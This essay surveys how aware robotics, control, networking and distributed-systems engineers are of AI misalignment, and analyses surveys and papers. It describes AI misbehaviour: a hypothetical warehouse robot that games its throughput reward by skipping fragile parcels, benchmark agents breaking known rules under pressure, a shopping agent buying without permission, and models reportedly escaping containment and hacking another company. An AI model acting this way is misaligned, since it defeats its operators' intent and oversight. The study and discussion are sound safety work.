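# Awareness of AI misalignment among engineers in robotics, control, networking and distributed systems

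## What is misalignment, and how does other engineers' work feed autonomous systems?

An AI system is misaligned when it perceives, plans and acts competently but pursues aims its developers or users did not intend. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces this worry back at least to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should be quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want.

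Misalignment is usually treated as a subject for the people who train AI models, but a model cannot move anything in a warehouse until other engineers have built the systems around it. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions over time without a person approving each one. Building one also draws on robotics, control engineering (designing feedback so that physical systems behave as required), networking, and distributed systems (the study of software that runs across many computers at once). Engineers in these four fields mostly do not train the models, but they determine much of what a model can reach, move and break.

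### A robot that leaves the fragile parcels

Suppose a language model directs a warehouse robot. The developers train the model by reinforcement learning, a method that adjusts a model to raise a numerical score, the reward, which here is the number of parcels moved per hour. The robot takes 20 seconds to move a sturdy parcel and 50 to move a fragile one, because it has to accelerate gently. One parcel in five is fragile. If the robot takes parcels as they come, it averages 26 seconds each, or about 138 an hour. If it skips the fragile ones, it moves 180. Training therefore pushes the model towards skipping fragile parcels, and nothing in the reward discourages this while sturdy parcels keep arriving.

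The case is hypothetical, but its parts exist. According to Fortune (2026), Nomagic has deployed a model for paying warehouse customers that turns images and written instructions into robot actions. Amazon has announced AI meant to let its robots understand natural-language commands. Digital Commerce 360 (2025) reported that another Amazon model, DeepFleet, will coordinate a fleet of more than a million robots.

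The score is ordinary too. *Stigmergic Graph Memory* (2026), a paper on warehouse scheduling, sets the objective as *C(H)/H*, the number of tasks completed by the end of a period divided by its length, provided that the tasks are feasible and no robots collide. In *Late Autumn*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had AI coding agents rewrite a warehouse planner for a simulated copy of a real floor, and throughput rose by 22 to 60 percent. The agents optimised only throughput, and Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the gains could have come at the expense of things they did not measure, such as energy use or the time each task takes. They report no abandoned parcels, but a parcel that was never delivered would show up in waiting times long before anyone noticed it in throughput.

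### Malfunction, accident, misuse

The problem with the robot was its specification, the written or coded statement of what a system should do or avoid. The developers wanted every parcel moved but specified a count instead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this goal misspecification, meaning that the stated goal is an imperfect proxy for the intended one. *AI Alignment* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) uses "reward hacking" for behaviour that does well on such a proxy but badly by human standards.

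Misalignment can occur even when the reward is faultless. The safety report describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had kept its skills but learned the wrong goal, a failure researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Something similar could happen in the warehouse if every fragile parcel at the training site were behind a broken lift. The model might learn to skip fragile parcels and keep skipping them at a site where the lift works.

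More familiar problems could also affect the vases. If a pressure sensor in the gripper fails and the robot drops them, that is a malfunction. If every part works and the robot crushes a vase in an unlabelled box, that is an accident. If a supervisor orders the robots to leave a rival seller's goods behind, that is misuse, and a robot perfectly aligned with its user would obey. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse.

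The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. For that reason, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort AI risks into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks (harms from the interaction of many people and systems, with no single one at fault). Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that burns out a transmission line because it did not know the line needed maintenance. They think standard safety engineering handles such mistakes well. Against misalignment, they borrow from computer security and treat the AI as an untrusted insider. Their definition of misalignment is fairly narrow, since the system has to cause harm "knowingly", but they use that word broadly enough to cover a learned bias, so the warehouse robot probably qualifies.

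Engineers' usual defences against breakdown do little against misalignment. A spare robot running the same model would treat the vases the same way. Switching to a better model may make the problem worse. The safety report cites early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that their training rewards by mistake.

Großmann fairly objects that almost any bad outcome can be called unintended afterwards, so harm alone cannot prove misalignment. He wants the intended goal fixed in advance. In the warehouse example, a delivery contract that predates the pile of vases would settle the question. If nobody had considered fragile goods, the argument for misalignment is weaker, and many real cases will be like this.

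Usage is also inconsistent. In July 2026 OpenAI models under internal test escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Großmann notes that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, called this a "misalignment incident". The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident monitor, attributes it to a malfunction. The safety report, as summarised by IISD, lists possible loss of control, where AI systems come to operate beyond anyone's power to direct them, under malfunctions. So an engineer who says she worries about AI malfunctions may mean misalignment or an ordinary hardware fault.

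METR's catalogue, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, lists 44 cases in which AI agents acted clearly against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke misaligned behaviour. Eighteen come from METR's own capability tests and most of the others from AI companies' publications. These cases show that such behaviour happens, but they can't be used to estimate how often. Most known cases are minor. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) describes a shopping agent that bought a product when the user had only asked it to find the cheapest one, and puts such events in a mild class, "deviation", that people can stop with little effort. The warehouse robot belongs in this class. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that some degree of misalignment would surprise nobody, while the argument that AI will disempower humanity needs a much stronger kind. An engineer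 can therefore accept that minor misalignment happens and still reject the argument that it will lead to catastrophe.

### What each layer contributes

The language model turns an order such as "clear aisle nine" into a list of jobs. Its written requirement is a high hourly count, which it meets. The warehouse's handling manual might also say that fragile parcels must leave the same day, while the reward omits this rule. Two sets of experiments suggest how much the manual would then affect the model's behavior.

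*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in 97 workplace scenarios where they could not fully meet their goal without breaking a rule. When the software around the agents kept pressing them to finish, 12 models broke a rule held in an internal document in 43.6 percent of runs. The figure was 8.5 percent when the user had stated the same rule in the request. The agents had nearly always seen the rule they broke, and in 89 percent of a sample of these violations, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) applied pressure through performance targets in 40 scenarios, five of them in logistics and industry. The share of runs with serious violations ranged from zero to 62.8 percent across 12 models. Neither study used robots, and both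 deliberately set the goal against the rule, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often agents would break rules in ordinary work. The results do show that putting a rule in an internal document is a weak way to get a model to follow it.

The motion controller computes the motor commands that keep the arm on its path. Its designers require it to respect limits on speed and force, and they lower the acceleration limit for a delicate load. This is good engineering, but it means a vase takes 50 seconds, so the reward favours leaving the vase behind.

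The network carries orders to the robots and position reports back. Its engineers promise that nearly every message will arrive intact within a set number of milliseconds, and the network delivers an order to skip a shelf as reliably as any other. The engineers' settings also help determine which other systems the model can reach. If the model had write access to the stock database, it could mark the vases as sold out.

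The scheduling software decides which robot does each job and what route it takes. Its engineers want to prevent collisions and lost jobs, and they can sometimes prove that they have. *Dynamic Haven Selection for Multi-Agent Pickup and Delivery in Constrained Warehouses* (2026) proves that, if only finitely many jobs arrive, every job released to the scheduler eventually finishes. This guarantee doesn't cover jobs the scheduler never receives, so the theorem still holds if the language model never submits the vases as jobs and they stay on the shelf.

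All four teams could pass their acceptance tests on this warehouse. *Correctness Boundaries of Typed Plans for Natural-Language Robot Fleet Control* (Tuzov, Vizitei and colleagues, 2026) describes a milder version of the problem in a simulated fleet of 20 robots that took orders in plain language. The paper separates the questions of whether a plan is well formed, whether it means what the operator meant, whether the robots can physically follow it, and whether the events that count as completion took place. A yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to any other. In one run, the planner reported that all robots had arrived when one had never moved, because an earlier replanning step had dropped that robot from the list to check. The cause was a bug, not misaligned aims. A dashboard for this warehouse would mislead its readers in the same way, because it would show every parcel as delivered but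 leave out the vases.

Systems engineers describe this gap by distinguishing verification from validation. The glossary of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities for AI safety, defines verification as showing that a system meets its specification, and validation as ensuring that the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps this distinction. The warehouse has passed verification four times, but nobody has validated it. The people best placed to do so may not be the ones who trained the model. The scheduling team has the job lists and could compare them with the stock on the shelves.

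### Four meanings of "safety"

Ask the four teams whether the warehouse is safe and all of them can truthfully say yes.

| Field | What "safety" usually means | In the warehouse | Do the abandoned vases breach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics | Nobody gets hurt | The arm slows down near people | No |
| Control engineering | The system stays inside a set of permitted states | Speed, position and grip force keep within limits | Only if the set includes a limit on waiting |
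| Distributed systems | A stated bad event never happens | Two robots never occupy the same spot | Only if the designers state a deadline |
| Networking | The service stays available and secure | Messages arrive and outsiders cannot forge them | No |

Safety in the roboticist's sense overlaps with misalignment only when the unintended aim endangers someone. A warehouse robot that learned to save time by passing close to workers would be misaligned, and speed limits near people would help whatever the cause. Much robot safety work is functional safety, the practice of preventing harm caused by faults in equipment or software, but this robot has no such fault.

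The set of permitted states comes closer, because a designer can include almost any measurable condition in it. Control engineers may also add a safety filter, which changes any proposed action that would take the system outside the set. A filter that checks only the robot's movements would correct nothing here, because leaving a vase alone is not a dangerous movement.

In distributed systems, "safety" has a technical meaning that dates to 1977, when the computer scientist Leslie Lamport distinguished safety properties (something bad never happens) from liveness properties (something good eventually happens). Tang and colleagues use "safety" in this sense. Their simulator checks every move for collisions, so a bad rewrite of the planner can slow the warehouse down but cannot make robots collide. The vases are a liveness failure. If the rule is "every parcel eventually leaves", waiting can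 never show that it has been violated. "No parcel waits more than 24 hours" can be checked with a timer because it is a safety property. Distributed systems engineers have also long designed for Byzantine faults, in which one computer in a group behaves arbitrarily and may send false messages.

Of the networking senses, security helps most against misalignment. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists access and permissions among the deployment features that affect how much damage a misaligned system could do, and Shah and colleagues rely on access restrictions and monitoring in case training fails to produce an aligned model. Availability is neutral at best, since a dependable network works as well for a misaligned model as for an aligned one.

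Security can limit the damage from an aim that nobody foresaw. Specifying permitted states and bad events helps only if someone has thought of a harm, such as a broken vase, and accounted for it, so much depends on whether the engineers who write those conditions have misalignment in mind.

### Levels of engagement

"Awareness" is too blunt a word for that. Take the engineer who maintains the warehouse's scheduler. Her engagement with misalignment could mean any of four things:

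1. She has heard of it, and can say roughly what it is.
2. She thinks it matters, either for warehouses or for the world at large.
3. She does research on it.
4. She changes her engineering practice because of it, say by adding the 24-hour limit and an alarm when the job list and the shelves disagree.

One of these can easily occur without the others. She may know the term well and still think misalignment is science fiction. She may publish on badly chosen rewards for years without calling the subject misalignment, so a search for the word would miss her. Or she may add the 24-hour limit because customers complained about late vases. That change improves the warehouse but isn't evidence of her views on AI.

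Each level needs a different kind of evidence. Surveys can measure the first two levels if their wording distinguishes misalignment from breakdown. Published papers provide evidence about the third. Standards and professional codes provide evidence about the fourth, though written requirements, including the handling manual, show only what engineers ought to do.

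## What do surveys show about what these engineers know and believe?

Nobody seems to have surveyed engineers in robotics, control, networking and distributed systems on whether they have heard of misalignment and whether they think it matters. The only poll that treats any of these fields as a group dates from 2017 and covers robotics, with questions about jobs and timing but not misalignment. Larger surveys do cover misalignment, or something near it, but they went to AI researchers, most of whom publish on machine learning, so the answers are evidence about a neighbouring field rather than about these engineers.

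### Robotics experts in 2017

Walsh (2018), in *Expert and Non-expert Opinion About Technological Unemployment*, polled three groups in January and February 2017. The 101 robotics experts were Fellows of the robotics society of the IEEE, a professional body for engineers, or authors at its 2016 robotics conference, ICRA. Another 200 respondents had published at AI conferences, and 548 were readers of a news article about a poker-playing program. Across seven of the eight questions, respondents marked which of 70 occupations they thought were at risk of automation within two decades. In the eighth, they estimated when there would be a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance that a computer could do most human professions at least as well as a typical human.

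| | Robotics experts | AI experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations at risk, out of 70 (mean) | 29.0 | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| 10% chance of human-level machines (median) | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| 50% chance (median) | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| 90% chance (median) | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |

Roboticists and AI experts gave similar answers, and the difference between them on occupations was not statistically significant. The latest dates deserve little weight because the last year on the form was 2100, followed by "after 2100" and "never". A median of 2118 therefore depends on how Walsh counted the people who ticked "after 2100".

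A sample of 101 is also small. If Walsh had asked the roboticists whether misalignment matters and half had said yes, the 95 percent margin of error would have been 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 101), or about 10 percentage points, so the share among all such roboticists could plausibly have been anywhere from 40 to 60 percent. That calculation assumes a random sample, but these roboticists volunteered. Comparisons between groups are even less precise, and the roboticists and the 200 AI experts would have had to differ by about 12 points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

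Walsh's results bear on misalignment only indirectly. A roboticist who expects human-level machines in 2065 has a reason to put off worrying about an AI takeover, and in 2017 roboticists had about as much reason to do so as AI researchers. The same roboticist could be well aware that a robot will skip fragile parcels if its reward only counts parcels, since that failure can occur with far less than human-level intelligence.

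The forecast dates are also outdated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that AI researchers' combined forecast for a 50 percent chance of a somewhat more demanding milestone moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. By spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that AI would complete eight-hour software tasks, with 80 percent success, by 2030 or earlier. That is much narrower than Walsh's milestone, but roboticists' expectations have probably changed too.

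### What AI researchers have heard of

The most direct test of whether people have heard of these ideas is Field's (2025) *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe). Field emailed 1,090 people and received 111 replies. Most of those emailed had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students in machine learning, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship.

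Respondents rated their familiarity with eight terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four of the terms came from machine learning. The other four came from AI safety:

- the AI alignment problem, which is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests
- scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise systems that become more capable than their supervisors
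- instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on
- coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed

| Term | Never heard of it or only heard of it, all respondents (%) | The same, academics (%) | Know it well or fairly well, all respondents (%) |
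|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33 | 30 | 47 |
| Scalable oversight | 58 | 63 | 23 |
| Instrumental convergence | 63 | 70 | 21 |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77 | 80 | 8 |
| Empirical risk minimization | 43 | 26 | – |
| Markov random fields | 41 | 44 | – |
| Logistic regression | 2 | 0 | – |
| Machine learning algorithms | 0 | 0 | – |

The table in Field's paper shows that more than 37 percent of the AI researchers had heard of instrumental convergence. In it, 37 percent knew at least a little about the term, and some of the other 63 percent had heard of it but knew nothing more. Field writes in the abstract that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who said they knew it well or fairly well. The abstract therefore understates how many AI researchers had heard of the term.

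More respondents knew something about the alignment problem than about empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in the theory of machine learning. Yet a third had at most heard of the alignment problem, even though the sample consisted largely of machine-learning researchers and included some safety specialists. Engineers who maintain routers or tune motor controllers have had less reason to meet the term, so they would probably score lower, though this is a guess. Field's test also measures vocabulary, so it would miss an engineer who works on badly chosen rewards under another name.

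Broader wording creates the opposite problem. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, reports a 2019 survey in which 524 authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, rated their own familiarity with AI safety. Only 3 percent chose "not familiar at all", and 15 percent said they were very familiar. But the survey defined AI safety as making systems "more robust, more trustworthy", and better at following the operator's intentions, which covers both breakdowns and misalignment. A roboticist who has spent ten years making grippers more reliable could truthfully claim to be very familiar with AI safety in this sense.

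Using the same definition, Zhang and colleagues found that 68 percent of the researchers wanted the field to give AI safety more priority. The figure was 49 percent in 2016, under a different definition, and Zhang and colleagues accept that the change of wording may explain some of the rise. When asked about "value alignment" as a separate challenge for companies and governments, the researchers rated it significantly less important than the American public did.

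*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected the judgments of 272 experts, recorded expertise in "lack of capability or robustness" separately from expertise in AI that pursues its own goals against human ones. The organisers chose these experts for their work on AI risk, so their answers don't show how widespread awareness of misalignment is.

### Are people who know less also less worried?

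Field also asked about beliefs, and 77 percent of respondents agreed that "technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" (the abstract gives 78). But 43 percent agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. Since 77 and 43 add up to 120, at least 20 percent must have agreed with both statements. Forty-two percent agreed that AGI, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best humans, is too far away to be worth worrying about.

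People can hold both views without contradicting themselves, just as someone can want the fire brigade to worry about fires and still think newspapers exaggerate them. But this means that agreeing with the statement commits a respondent to very little. The statement is also about what AI researchers should worry about, so a network engineer could agree with it without changing anything they do.

The people who knew least about AI safety tended to be the least concerned. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest. Among those who knew instrumental convergence, 29 percent thought that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41 percent of those unfamiliar with it. Based on these results, Field suggests that scepticism may come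 more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with its premises.

If Field is right, telling engineers in the four fields about misalignment would make many of them take it seriously, but the evidence is thin. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the view that catastrophic risks are overstated, so one accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the other. A few safety researchers may account for much of that correlation. Field's average scores for them are all multiples of one-seventh, so the group apparently had seven members. They knew the vocabulary, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry.

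Worrying about AI could also lead people to read more about it, and Grace and colleagues raise this possibility about their own respondents. Respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median probability of 9 percent that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, compared with 5 percent among those who had thought little about them.

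Field also ran an experiment that bears on whether unfamiliarity causes unconcern. Each respondent read one of four short passages, assigned at random, including an explanation of the alignment problem by the AI researcher Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. If ignorance were the main obstacle, we might expect Russell's explanation to have had a larger effect. But only 87 people got past this stage, about 22 per passage, and five minutes of reading is a weak intervention. Unfamiliarity and unconcern are probably linked among AI researchers, but it is still unclear whether learning more would change anyone's mind.

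### Extinction, alignment and more ordinary worries

The best-known survey of AI researchers is the one Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023 for AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and offered $50 for a reply. They received 2,778 replies, from 15 percent of the working addresses.

Press coverage focused on extinction. The median respondent gave a 5 percent probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a version of the question that named human inability to control AI as the cause, and their median was 10 percent. These numbers are rough, since the narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it. But they do show that many AI researchers don't treat the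 danger as negligible.

Respondents also answered a less famous set of questions about misalignment, after reading a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI will deliver precisely what people request, which may not be what they want. The robot that leaves the fragile parcels is an example. A majority considered the problem important, with 41 percent calling it very important and another 13 percent putting it among the most important in the field. Fifty-seven percent thought it harder than other problems in AI. On the whole, though, respondents didn't think it more valuable to work on today than other problems.

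The extinction questions drew heavy criticism. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* (2024), Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, said he had declined to take part because many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective. He objected that some assumed AI would eventually surpass humans. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher, took part and regretted it because the questions did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed to funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that prioritises AI risk. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics.

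Katja Grace responded to concerns about selection bias and funding in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025). She noted that the invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so it gave worried people little extra reason to take part. About 95 percent of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few sceptics could have quit partway through. People who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5 percent. She argued that funding for such surveys was easy to find, so her team had little reason to please anyone. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) add that most demographic groups responded at similar rates.

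Grace's argument about who replied to the survey is much stronger than the opposing one. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who had chosen to attend a Harvard talk on the subject answered an adapted version of the extinction question before the talk began, and their median was around 50 percent. The wording and date also differed, but self-selection that strong would be hard to miss in the survey results.

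The objection to the questions themselves is harder to answer. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of the risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how researchers asked. Van Erven's complaint applies to the extinction questions, but Dietterich's complaint about assumed machines doesn't apply to them as worded. The questions on Russell's argument are less open to these objections because they name a mechanism and don't ask for probabilities, though summarizing only one side's case may have made people more likely to call it important.

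*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from people who had published AI papers, surveyed in June and July 2024. The survey included an open question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and did not ask for probabilities. The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into 51 categories, allowing up to three per answer. Malicious use was the most common worry at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) and jobs (7.1). Alignment and control came to 4.0 percent and existential risk to 3.4.

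O'Donovan and colleagues treat the 3 percent as a corrective to talk of extinction, which it is as far as priorities go. But a question about one main worry doesn't count the people for whom misalignment comes second. Someone who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity may still worry most about misinformation. The AI Impacts respondents look much like that, since 86 percent of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern.

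The coding also splits related fears into separate categories. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the coding, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3 percent "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning future AI. Adding existential risk to alignment and control gives at most 7.4 percent, about the same as jobs. Smaller categories, such as disempowerment (1.0 percent) and advanced AI (2.0 percent), would raise the total slightly. Misalignment is therefore a minority worry among people who work on AI, about as common as other worries.

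In these results, AI researchers at firms agreed more often than those at universities that the public worries too much about AI's risks. They were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7 percent, compared with 4 percent of university researchers). Practising engineers in the four fields mostly work for firms, so they might lean the same way, although their work can be very different from that of an AI researcher at a software company.

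### Who received the invitations, and who replied

All these results depend on the sampling frame, the list of people from whom a survey draws its respondents. The frames for surveys of AI researchers look similar.

| Survey | Sampling frame | Replies | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | NeurIPS and ICML authors | 524 | 17% |
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six AI venues | 2,778 | 15% |
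| Field | Mostly NeurIPS authors | 111 | 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | Authors in four arXiv categories | 4,260 | 4–8% |

O'Donovan and colleagues recruited the most widely. They invited 99,516 people who had written papers on arXiv, a public research repository, in artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision, or computation and language. They did not use arXiv's separate categories for robotics, control, networking and distributed computing.

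Some engineers were included anyway. Authors can list a paper in more than one category, so a roboticist who trains a gripper by reinforcement learning may well have listed the paper under machine learning too. The AI Impacts survey could also reach engineers through their machine learning papers. The participants who agreed to be named include Jan Peters and Peter Stone, both well known for work on robot learning.

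These engineers are not a representative sample of their fields. Cross-listing selects people who already use machine learning and read its literature, so they are more likely than their colleagues to have come across misalignment. An engineer who proves that a warehouse scheduler never loses a job, for example, has no reason to list the paper under AI. The surveys of AI researchers therefore probably overstate how many people in the four fields have heard of misalignment. It is harder to guess whether they overstate or understate how many are concerned about it.

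The responses might still be useful. If one in twenty of O'Donovan and colleagues' 4,260 respondents worked mainly on robotics, that would be 213 people, twice Walsh's sample. If the team kept the category of each respondent's paper, a breakdown by category would be the easiest new evidence to get.

Later surveys have mostly sampled the same population. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey about whether AI could have experiences, drew its 582 researchers from the same six venues as AI Impacts. Every sampling frame so far consists largely of people who publish. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may underweight industry researchers who work on products. Engineers who install robots or run data centres are even less likely to appear on an author list.

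Survey results also depend on who replies. Of Field's 111 respondents, 77 percent, or about 85 people, agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but another 979 people received the invitation and did not answer. Agreement among all 1,090 could be anywhere from 8 percent, if every nonrespondent would have disagreed, to 98 percent, if every one would have agreed. Neither extreme is believable, but if the nonrespondents were evenly split, the overall figure would be 53 percent, and the 111 answers cannot rule that out. The usual margin of error, about 8 points here, covers only the variation from random sampling.

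Surveys of this kind usually have low response rates, and reported rates can differ even for the same survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6 percent, which counts the 7,595 people who started the questionnaire, while AI Impacts reports 4 percent for the same survey, which counts only the 4,260 whose answers were analysed. Information about non-respondents is more helpful than a high response rate. Zhang and colleagues found that their respondents had weaker citation records and were more likely to work in universities than non-respondents.

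A proper survey of the four fields is feasible. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026) reports a survey of early-career mathematicians about AI, which shows that a single discipline can be surveyed. Roboticists have also answered ethics questionnaires, as in *Exploring the ethical sensitivity of Ph.D. students in robotics* (2024). Walsh has already shown that ICRA's author list works as a sampling frame, and the main conferences on control, networking and distributed computing publish equivalent lists.

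A survey would cost a modest amount, about $19,000 per field at the $50 per reply that AI Impacts paid. A margin of error of 5 percentage points requires about 384 replies per field, or about 3,840 invitations at a 10 percent response rate.

The survey's wording would need more care than its budget. Field's terms are too specialised, and Zhang and colleagues' definition would count engineers who only work on breakdowns. A better survey would first describe the behaviour, perhaps with the example of the warehouse robot, and then ask respondents whether they have seen anything like it, what they would call it, and whose job it is to prevent it. The word "misalignment" would appear only after these questions.

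## Do roboticists address misalignment in their research?

Some roboticists address misalignment, though they rarely use the word. Research on teaching robots what people want deals directly with unintended aims. Most of the field's recent work on AI-driven robots concerns physical hazards such as hot stoves and heavy boxes. Few robotics papers discuss effects on society.

### Ethics and social impact in robotics papers

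*The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* (2026) is the largest count, covering nearly 50,000 papers posted to arXiv's robotics category between 2015 and early 2026. The researchers used DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight language model, to check the full text of each paper for mentions of sustainability, ecological impact or social impact, and required quotations where possible. About 6 percent of the papers mentioned social impact, and under 2 percent mentioned each of the other two. These shares hardly changed in a decade, while the number of papers grew from 80 in the first quarter of 2015 to more than 3,100 in the first quarter of 2026.

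To check DeepSeek-V3's results, the team had three other models read 500 of the papers. They also found few mentions, most often of social impact. The team also ran DeepSeek-V3 200 times on each of two papers, and its answers about impact stayed the same. But both papers were easy cases, one on the mathematics of mechanical linkages and the other on monitoring forests, and the team reports no comparison with human readers.

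*The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* argues that errors matter little across so many papers, but this holds only for random errors, not for a consistent bias. If DeepSeek-V3 wrongly labeled 3 percent of the papers that never mention social impact as mentioning it, the true figure would be about 3 percent, not 6. On the harder question of whether sustainability motivated the research, the share of papers marked yes ranged from 2 to 15 percent across the four models.

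The main limitation is that nobody asked the model about misalignment. A paper predicting that care robots will ease loneliness would count as mentioning social impact, while a paper about robots that exploit badly written rewards would count only if it also discussed society. The share of papers that deal with misalignment could therefore be higher or lower than 6 percent. The code and data are public and the analysis cost about $250, so someone could cheaply get a better count by rerunning it with a prompt that describes unintended aims and doesn't depend on the word "misalignment".

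Older figures are much lower. Prates, Avelar and Lamb (*On Quantifying and Understanding the Role of Ethics in AI Research*, 2018) searched paper titles up to 2017 for 28 terms such as "ethics", "privacy" and "accountability", and discarded irrelevant matches by hand. Their yearly counts add up to 31 matches in 19,368 titles at ICRA and 20 in 15,005 at IROS, the other large robotics conference. Across both conferences, that is about one match per 670 titles. Neither had any matches from 2013 to 2015.

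However, searching only titles misses many relevant papers. In papers whose abstracts Prates and colleagues could also search, an ethics term in the abstract appeared in the title only about 12 percent of the time. If robotics papers are similar, a search of their abstracts would have found ethics terms in about 1.3 percent of them. The search terms also left out "safety", "reward" and "alignment". The team considered "control" but dropped it because in robotics the word usually refers to control systems.

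At the other extreme, *Past, Present, and Future* (Spitale, Axelsson and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 216 papers from 2012 to 2022 on robots meant to support people's wellbeing, for example by leading meditation sessions, and found that 41 percent mentioned ethical implications.

| Study | What counted | What was searched | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prates and colleagues | 28 ethics-related terms | Titles | 0.15% |
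| *The Sustainability Gap in Robotics* | Social impact | Full texts, read by a model | 6% |
| Spitale and colleagues | Any ethical implication | Full texts, read by people | 41% |

Part of the gap, but not most of it, comes from how Spitale and colleagues chose their papers. A paper could qualify by discussing the ethics of a robot's emotional abilities, and 36 of the 216 were mainly about ethics. Without those, roughly 53 of the remaining 180 papers, or 29 percent, would still mention an ethical implication. "Any ethical implication" is also a broader category than social impact, and full papers contain much that their titles leave out.

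The subject matter probably also contributes. A robot that comforts someone with dementia raises questions about privacy and deception that a better gripper does not. Studies with human participants often need approval from an ethics board, and 47 percent of the wellbeing papers disclosed approval from the researchers' institution.

Even these papers seem to contain little about misalignment, though they often discuss dignity, privacy, trust and emotional attachment. Spitale and colleagues found a lack of attention to opt-outs, kill switches and the predictability of the robot's behaviour, the topics on their list closest to misalignment.

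### Safety tests for robots run by AI models

Roboticists have begun using language and vision models to control robots, which has led to tests of whether the models recognise danger. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) introduced Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. "Semantic safety" is their term for common-sense rules too numerous to list, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove. They generated scenarios from hospital injury reports and from photographs of homes and offices that an AI model had edited to add dangers. The model being tested had to decide whether an instruction was undesirable in each scenario.

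Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers matched the benchmark's 83.6 percent of the time. The researchers then gave it a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules, most of which a model had written from the edited photographs. With the best constitution, agreement rose to 87.7 percent.

The paper's headline score, 84.3 percent, is lower because it averages that result with a second test, which Sermanet and colleagues use as a stand-in for a model with bad values. In this test, the prompt told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed, but that it must still obey any constitution it had. Agreement fell to 33.6 percent without a constitution and was 80.9 percent with the best one. The test is easier than real misalignment would be, because the prompt ordered the model to follow the rules, and a misaligned model might not.

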